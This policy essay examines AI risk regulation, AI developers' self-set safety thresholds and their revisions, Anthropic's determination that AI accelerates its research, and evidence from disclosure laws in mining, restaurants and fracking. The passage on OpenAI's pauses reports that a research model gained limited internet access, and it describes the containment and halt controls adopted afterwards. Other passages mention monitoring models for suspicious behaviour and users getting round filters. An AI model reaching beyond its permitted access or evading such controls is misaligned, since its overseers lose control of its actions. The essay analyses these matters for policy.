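Casper and colleagues worry that calls for more evidence can prevent action. They describe a "deny and delay" pattern in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries funded doubtful research and then argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. They print three anonymous calls for more evidence and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from congressional testimony about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

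The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because someone facing a false alarm would ask for better evidence in much the same words.

Their logical point is stronger. Companies hold much of the evidence, and if the state won't make them disclose it until there is evidence of danger, the state may never get it. Ignorance about the risks is therefore a reason to pass disclosure rules rather than postpone them. Casper and colleagues think ignorance can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive limits, so they are closer to the supporters of disclosure first than their title suggests. They mainly disagree with people who want evidence before passing even disclosure rules.

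They also answer the industry's fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They say that if limits follow, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. That seems right, but it assumes that policymakers will act on the evidence rather than just ask for more of it.

### What waiting costs

A simple calculation helps to show what the disagreement depends on. The numbers are invented, and the costs are in billions of dollars.

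Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a capability is dangerous. Limiting it would lose benefits worth 10 a year if it is harmless and nothing if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 10, or 8 a year. Without a limit, the loss would be zero if the capability is harmless and H a year if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is 0.2H a year.

Developers must disclose with or without a provisional limit. After one year, everyone knows whether the capability is dangerous, and legislators immediately adopt the right rule, so the only decision is whether to impose a provisional limit during that year. The loss from waiting is 0.2H without the limit and 8 with it, so the loss is smaller with the limit when H is above 40.

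If H is 20, the state should wait without a limit, which carries an expected harm of 4. If H is 100, the expected harm of waiting without one is 20, and the limit is the better choice even though the capability is probably harmless. In general, the limit is better when the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance that the capability is dangerous, is greater than the benefit it might destroy, multiplied by the chance that the capability is safe.

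It is hard to say whether H is above or below 40 in reality. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the added yearly chance of a major epidemic at 1.2 percentage points. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year. Valuing a life at $10 million makes H equal to 12. If the epidemic killed a million people, H would be 120. The cost of the limit is just as uncertain, so these figures are not a sound basis for choosing a policy.

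The example also assumes that disclosure works perfectly. If the truth instead takes five years to emerge under either rule, waiting without a limit costs H in total and waiting with one costs 40, so the break-even point is still 40. Slow learning therefore favours neither side, but it makes the wrong provisional rule five times as expensive, which is a good reason to argue harder about that rule and to pay for better testing.

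Disclosure might also make a dangerous capability look safe. Suppose a year of published tests clears every harmless capability but also half of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 capabilities like this one, 20 are dangerous. The tests clear 10 of those along with the 80 harmless ones, so a cleared capability still has a 10 in 90 chance of being dangerous, or about 11%. It would then be right to lift the limit if H is below 80 and to keep it if H is higher, even though the tests cleared the capability.

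The other doubtful assumption is that a limit does no damage beyond its yearly cost. A limit may slow learning, because people can't discover what is wrong with a model they can't use. If it takes three years to learn the truth under a limit and one year without it, the limit costs 24 while the state waits, and H must be above 120 to justify it.

Legislators may also be slow to remove a limit that turned out to be needless. If they take until the end of the fifth year, the limit's expected cost is 40, and the break-even point rises to 200. This is the best argument for waiting without a limit. But legislators can be just as slow to impose one. If they take five years to limit a capability that turned out to be dangerous, waiting without a limit costs H, and the provisional limit is better whenever H is above 8.

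| Change to the example | Expected cost of waiting without a limit | Expected cost of waiting under a limit | The limit is cheaper if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2H | 8 | 40 |
| The truth takes five years to emerge under either rule | H | 40 | 40 |
| The truth takes three years to emerge under a limit and one year without | 0.2H | 24 | 120 |
| A needless limit lasts five years | 0.2H | 40 | 200 |
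| A needed limit takes five years to pass | H | 8 | 8 |
| Developers publish the model's weights, and any harm lasts ten years | 2H | 8 | 4 |

The last row covers a release that nobody can undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights during the first year, a limit in the second year comes too late because other people already have copies. In that case, a provisional limit is worth having even if H is less than half of what the limit might cost.

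Much therefore depends on whether it is harder to lift a limit or to impose one. Other fields have had both problems, and the answer for AI isn't known. Imposing a limit may be harder, because companies that lose money under it have a strong incentive to get rid of it, while the people it protects are mostly unaware of it. The fate of SB 1047 and of New York's release clause is consistent with this. But no American state has yet had to lift a limit on frontier AI risk, so nobody has seen how long that would take.

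### What should apply in the meantime

Disclosure rules and limits can be used together, with limits governing what companies may do while officials learn from the disclosures. A legislature that requires disclosure still has to choose an interim rule. If it sets none, the companies' own thresholds apply, and in the example that choice can do far more harm than a needless limit.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, would rather shorten the wait for a limit than restrict anyone during it. They want governments to avoid overregulating for now while they build expertise, gain access to information and give agencies flexible authority. They think this would put almost no burden on companies, and that a government that starts preparing only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. In the example, an agency that could impose a needed limit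 in one year instead of five would raise the break-even point from 8 to 40. That makes waiting without a limit much easier to defend, though not in a state that has only a slow legislature.

The same reasoning applies to a provisional limit that expires after a year unless officials renew it. A needless limit is then less likely to last five years, and the break-even point could fall from 200 back towards 40. In August 2026, ARI proposed a related approach in which developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and information from audits would inform the next revision of those standards.

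Lawmakers can also reduce the benefit lost to a provisional limit by choosing carefully what it forbids. A ban on creating Heron would stop almost all research on it, but a ban on selling it to the general public would still let the company and outside testers study it and vetted laboratories use it for medicine. Suppose the sales ban preserves half of the benefit and vetted users do no harm. The limit would then reduce the benefit by 5 a year if Heron is harmless, or 4 in expectation, and it would be worth having if H is above 20.

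Requiring disclosure before setting limits is easiest to justify when the harm is frequent, modest and repairable. AI-written scams, for example, are common enough that officials can learn a great deal from a year of reports, and the state can still act afterwards. AI help with biological weapons is close to the opposite case, because a year without an attack would be almost no evidence that the risk is low, and a single attack could do more harm than decades of an unnecessary limit.

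## What have developers done with the freedom to set their own thresholds?

Until a legislature sets a limit, the only thresholds that can hold back a dangerous model are the developer's own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their thresholds by early 2025 and explain how they would stay below them. According to the UK government, they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases, if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below the company's threshold.

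Governments meant to help set the thresholds. The companies agreed to take advice from their home governments where appropriate, and the UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 countries would develop shared risk thresholds. But neither the American transparency laws nor the EU's code of practice sets a threshold, so in practice the companies have chosen their own.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, although the Seoul commitments covered both. xAI's framework had conditions only for halting a release, and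 Cohere's had neither.

### One danger at five companies

Most of the frameworks cover help with biological weapons. The table below compares one threshold from each of five companies. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current in December 2026. The others come from the framework versions that METR compared a year earlier.

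| Company | What crosses the threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The company keeps or improves its current protections, including filters on dangerous answers, vetted access and security against theft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
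| OpenAI ("High") | Help that enables novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, with security controls during development | OpenAI; its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Safeguards, and a halt if they aren't ready | Google DeepMind; an internal safety council reviews how it applies the framework |
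| Meta ("Critical") | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development stops | Meta |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize" | Conditions for halting a release, but none for halting development | xAI |

The thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not specify a likelihood of harm, so they are closer to capability thresholds than risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it contains no number.

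*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues that one company might judge a model too dangerous to release while another passes a very similar one. The wording in the table could allow this. Heron can help a trained biologist but not a beginner, so it would probably fall below the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI, which concern people with only basic training. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the attacker's resources, so it covers a skilled attacker with little money, and Heron would cross it if its help added enough expected harm.

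Developers also use different baselines. Suppose an improved Heron can guide a beginner through every step, but a rival already gives away a model that does the same. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, when nobody had that help, so Heron would cross its threshold, but Meta could argue that Heron doesn't "uniquely" enable anything. Koessler and colleagues warned about this problem with baselines.

Much also depends on words like "significant" and "meaningful", which two careful teams could read differently. Ayobami proposes that regulators define each level with examples of tasks a model can do. That would reduce the disagreement, though someone would still have to decide whether a new task is as dangerous as the listed ones.

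Even a well-placed threshold does little if the safeguards behind it fail. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, had left it with less protection than it thought for eleven months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap affected the company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic still rated the risk as low. Outsiders learned about the gap because Anthropic's own framework requires regular risk reports.

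### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework is the easiest to follow over time because the company publishes a dated list of changes and its reasons for them. The first version, from September 2023, included a promise to pause training if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

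Anthropic made the first big revision to its framework in October 2024. It had planned to apply stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. It replaced this threshold with a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but doesn't automatically require them. It said the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't need those safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their tests, and added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Most of this looks like learning, since the company gave technical reasons and made the framework stricter in one respect, but the changes also made it easier to keep releasing models.

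The revision of May 14, 2025 is harder to interpret. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models that might help novices make weapons, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that large numbers of users were more likely to get unrestricted access by tricking the filters than through theft of the model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The argument may well be right, but given the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it understood the threat better or because it wasn't ready to meet the original requirement.

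Then, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its policy that dropped the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed to Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause or delay when its safety measures did not keep up with its models, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

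Some conditional promises to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
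- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and it is also the one in which the public would benefit most from a company pausing. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but it is not required to.

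Under the old version of its framework, Anthropic stated which safeguards would keep risk at an acceptable level and committed to pausing without them. That commitment was less firm than it sounded. Ayobami noticed in 2025 that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. Anthropic could also rewrite the whole framework, as it eventually did. It now mostly commits to explaining its decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the change as the framework's most significant update yet.

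Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But he credits the company for admitting this openly, which he thinks is much better than silently breaking its promise later or changing the policy just before a release.

The rewrite also added useful disclosures, including a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals with target dates. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that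 failure would have been embarrassing.

The change reflects both learning and a weaker commitment, but Anthropic learned mostly about its competitors and governments. It didn't justify dropping the promise by showing that models were less dangerous than it had feared. It kept the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it could not commit to following them alone. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply these recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. This is a fairly strong admission, from a company that tried setting its own thresholds, that such thresholds are hard to maintain under competition.

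### OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in different directions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered the risk of extremely persuasive models. Its second version, from April 2025, dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. Five months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The companies had access to much the same public research on persuasion, so it is hard to attribute both changes to the evidence. They seem to have disagreed about what belongs in a framework for severe harm.

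OpenAI also removed its lower risk levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that in 2024 OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models "medium" because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. The 2025 version of its framework has only "High" and "Critical" levels. The change removed an early public sign that models were getting closer to the dangerous levels, though it didn't make any model easier to release, because a medium rating hadn't prevented release.

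The more serious weakening in OpenAI's second version is a clause that lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. The clause resembles Anthropic's old footnote, so both companies' promises depended partly on how the least careful competitor behaved.

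Google DeepMind's new threshold looks more like learning, since it gives the company another danger to test for. It strengthens the framework only if the company sets it low enough for a real model to reach.

### How Anthropic decided that AI was accelerating its research

The most important threshold in Anthropic's current framework concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction. If that began, the company's AI systems could gain other dangerous capabilities before it had time to prepare safeguards.

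Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further.

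Doubling the overall rate of progress can require tripling the rate of algorithmic progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate brings two years' gain, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

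Researchers would have to work faster still, because they also need computers to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computation for experiments matter equally. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress requires about nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that this would take roughly four to nine times as much labour at the start, perhaps rising to ten as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. These rough figures suggest that the threshold comes long after AI has begun to transform the company's research.

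Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold should catch the start of runaway improvement. It also admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

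A skeptic could suspect that Anthropic revised the threshold to avoid meeting it. The revision took effect on July 8, a week before the company assessed its models for its August report, and the company then estimated its acceleration at just below the threshold. But Anthropic concluded four months later that it had met the revised threshold, so any attempt to avoid that result didn't last long.

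METR had been checking Anthropic's judgments on this since the first risk report in February. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic asked the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it can automate all of it.

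In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a figure of 1.97.

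METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it left readers with a much firmer impression than the company's own researchers had, since the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

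### A doubling that outsiders can't check

METR published a broader investigation on November 5. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free. The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

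METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it. But Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Most of the benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear right answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

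A threshold of two is well inside that range, so the answer depends on the burden of proof, as it did with Heron's estimated risk.

The public also has less evidence than METR had. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers accelerate, which is a legitimate worry because any developer could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that both METR and Anthropic researchers found hard to interpret.

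Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted material, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner compares the filings for Anthropic's planned share offering, in which the company moved towards the same view. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

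Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company developed the models, and a company that waits for the scores may act months late. To that extent, Anthropic's threshold is more cautious than one based only on observed results. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a benchmark, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone following the company's safety documents could have missed the news.

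Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans ambitious research on security. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or the models themselves. It will test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on its progress, with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security against attackers backed by leading states.

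It is also unclear whether Anthropic's remaining promises to delay now apply. They apply only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. The November 10 determination concerned the pace of progress across models. A day earlier, the company wrote that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic expects to have a model that meets it soon. Even if it does, the promises require a delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals all have strong safeguards.

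Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own research, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because the companies may use AI differently and each relied on its own index. But The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Without a shared definition, it is hard to tell whether the research had changed in those weeks or the company was just describing it differently.

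### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, although no law set a risk limit that required it to. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another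 before release.

These pauses are the best evidence that companies will sometimes restrain themselves even though an idle training programme is expensive and gives rivals time to catch up. Since nobody was hurt, the September event doesn't obviously fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, so California's law might not have required a report.

But both pauses were short, and the one in September was a response to a specific incident that engineers could investigate and fix. A capability threshold may require a much longer stop. If a model can help a novice make a weapon and nobody knows how to prevent that, a company might have to hold the model back for months while competitors sell something similar. Anthropic considered that situation in February and decided not to promise to wait.

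## Has compulsory disclosure changed companies' conduct in other fields?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to loosen their own risk thresholds, so a transparency law can restrain them only if it creates pressure in the other direction. Disclosure laws in other industries have sometimes created such pressure. In the better studies, companies required to disclose more about themselves cut injuries or pollution by roughly 10%. Other disclosure rules achieved very little, including a New York City law on automated hiring tools that few employers visibly followed.

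### How publishing something could change it

Disclosure may lead customers to take their business elsewhere. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review website Yelp began showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low scorers fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. Investors may sell their shares, neighbours may protest, and employees may complain or leave. Officials may learn whom to inspect, and legislators may learn what to ban.

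Injured people may also use the information in court, but this is often difficult. In fracking, companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) note in *Internalizing Externalities* that lawsuits over the resulting pollution often fail because nobody can prove which company caused it.

Disclosure may lead managers to change their company's conduct without outside pressure, because they now measure something they used to ignore or can see that a rival does better. Bonetti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tomar, which found that American companies reporting their greenhouse gas emissions cut them mainly because they compared themselves with one another.

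Researchers usually test a disclosure rule by comparing the companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. If injuries fall by 15% at the covered companies and by 5% at the others, they credit the rule with a fall of about 10 percentage points. The comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and most of the disputes below are about that assumption.

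### Publicity on top of inspections

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to include their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to file a notice within four business days of receiving an official order about imminent danger. The safety records were already on a government website, so the law only put them where investors would look.

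*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by 151 companies that had to include mine-safety records in their financial reports with mines that had other owners. Relative to the other mines, safety citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13%. Workers also produced less per hour, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

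Investors seem to have supplied at least some of the pressure. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after a company filed a notice of imminent danger. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as they did when the order appeared only on the government website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*

The main doubt about the result is that public anger after the disaster may have pushed listed companies harder than private ones. Christensen and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups had reacted to a 2006 mine-safety law, which followed similar accidents and applied to both. This makes the explanation less likely, but the reaction in 2010 could still have been different. Mine operators also report injuries themselves, so some of the fall could be due to underreporting.

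Federal inspectors visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. They can fine owners for breaking safety standards and sometimes close the mine. The results are therefore evidence of what publicity adds to legal limits, not of what it would do alone.

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years, but customers rarely saw the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window.

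Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied inspections from 1996 to 1998 and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before the grades were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. They also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, using the rest of California and other digestive illnesses for comparison.

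That last figure became one of the best-known results in the debate about disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that it came up in 61% of the debates they identified over adopting restaurant grades. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grades after the original study.

Ho and colleagues had accepted the figure themselves and wanted to use hospital admissions in an experiment in Seattle. When they calculated how large the experiment would have to be, they found that admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. So they re-examined Los Angeles, using 26 years of hospital data instead of five, plus records of illnesses that doctors had to report.

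These data showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from one egg ranch. Los Angeles's salmonella rate was already falling before restaurants got their grades. In 1998, the first year of grading, it fell by 20%, compared with 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading policies, they found almost the same apparent effect.

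Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in illness in Los Angeles still stands out compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it isn't statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. But such an effect can't explain why illness in those counties was falling before 1998.

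The health benefit is therefore unproven, though it may still exist, since Ho and colleagues admit that better research designs couldn't detect even a substantial effect. They also didn't re-test the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project reports that grades in San Diego drifted upwards and that inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently. It cites Daniel Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, which drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions.

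### Publicity without much of a limit

Fracking is a better test of disclosure alone because federal law regulated it lightly. Congress had exempted it from the drinking-water rules on injecting chemicals underground, except when companies injected diesel fuel. Between 2010 and 2015, many states began to require companies to disclose where and when they fracked each well and which chemicals they used. Most of these disclosures went into a public online database.

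Bonetti and colleagues looked for the effect of disclosure rules in rivers and lakes instead of in companies' reports. Their sample has 154,324 wells in 16 states and 325,351 water measurements from 2006 to 2019. They tracked four substances that are unusually concentrated in fracking wastewater, and compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's disclosure rule.

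Concentrations fell by 9% to 14% after disclosure became compulsory, although the result for bromide, one of the four substances, was generally not statistically significant. The usual spike in pollution three to six months after drilling began shrank by 22%. Companies also had fewer spills. Other measures of water quality didn't improve in the same way, and neither did water near conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover. These comparisons make it less likely that something other than disclosure caused the improvement.

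Local pressure probably explains much of the improvement. News coverage, protests and volunteering for anti-fracking groups all increased soon after the rules took effect, and the water improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group.

States chose when to adopt these disclosure rules, so public opposition could have led to both the rules and the cleaner water. Bonetti and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the timing of the rules was plausibly unrelated to public opposition. It is harder to tell how much the improvement mattered, because earlier research had found concentrations well below toxic levels even where fracking raised them.

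The Clean Water Act also applied to fracking, and some states had rules on wastewater and well construction, though accounting for the state rules didn't change the result. States could ban fracking, as New York did, so companies elsewhere had another reason to behave well.

Since 2010, American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions publicly. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't and found that reporting cut emission rates by 7%. No federal limit on carbon dioxide applied to existing plants when the programme began. But burning less fuel for the same electricity also saves money, so plant owners may have needed little pressure to cut emissions.

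A well-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. It requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell a great deal over the following decade, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as a success.

The US Toxics Release Inventory is much weaker evidence that disclosure changes companies' conduct than it looks. Nobody collected comparable data before the programme began, so researchers can't compare the trend before and after. Bonetti and colleagues note that researchers have had to study share prices when the first figures came out, or trends in later years only. Other environmental rules tightened over the same period, and some of the listed chemicals were already subject to limits, so any fall in releases may have had other causes.

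Factories also often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so they can report a reduction by changing the estimate. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always appear in the readings.

### Rules that companies could avoid

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 required companies with a yearly turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement on what they had done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. As passed, it let a company comply by stating that it had done nothing. It set no measure of progress and no direct fine for failing to publish, though the government could ask a court to order a company to do so. An independent review for the government reported in 2019 that an estimated 40% of the companies covered weren't complying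 at all, and that some others treated the statement as a box-ticking exercise.

Forced labour was already a crime in Britain, but British officials had little power over a supplier's factory abroad. The 40% figure concerns paperwork, so it doesn't prove that the act had no effect on slavery. But many companies could ignore the act for years without consequence, so it probably didn't put much pressure on them.

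New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, has a more demanding disclosure rule. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test each tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so they may not represent employers across the city.

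Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how they described their hiring process. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

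The law requires a bias audit but doesn't limit bias. Federal discrimination law comes closer to setting a limit. Under a common rule of thumb, possible discrimination is suggested when one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times another's. A tool that selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones has a ratio of 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told other researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

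Withholding a bad result makes financial sense for an employer. Publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while staying silent risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day if the city detects the violation. One employer changed its conduct by not using its tools for jobs in New York, but nobody knows whether its hiring became fairer.

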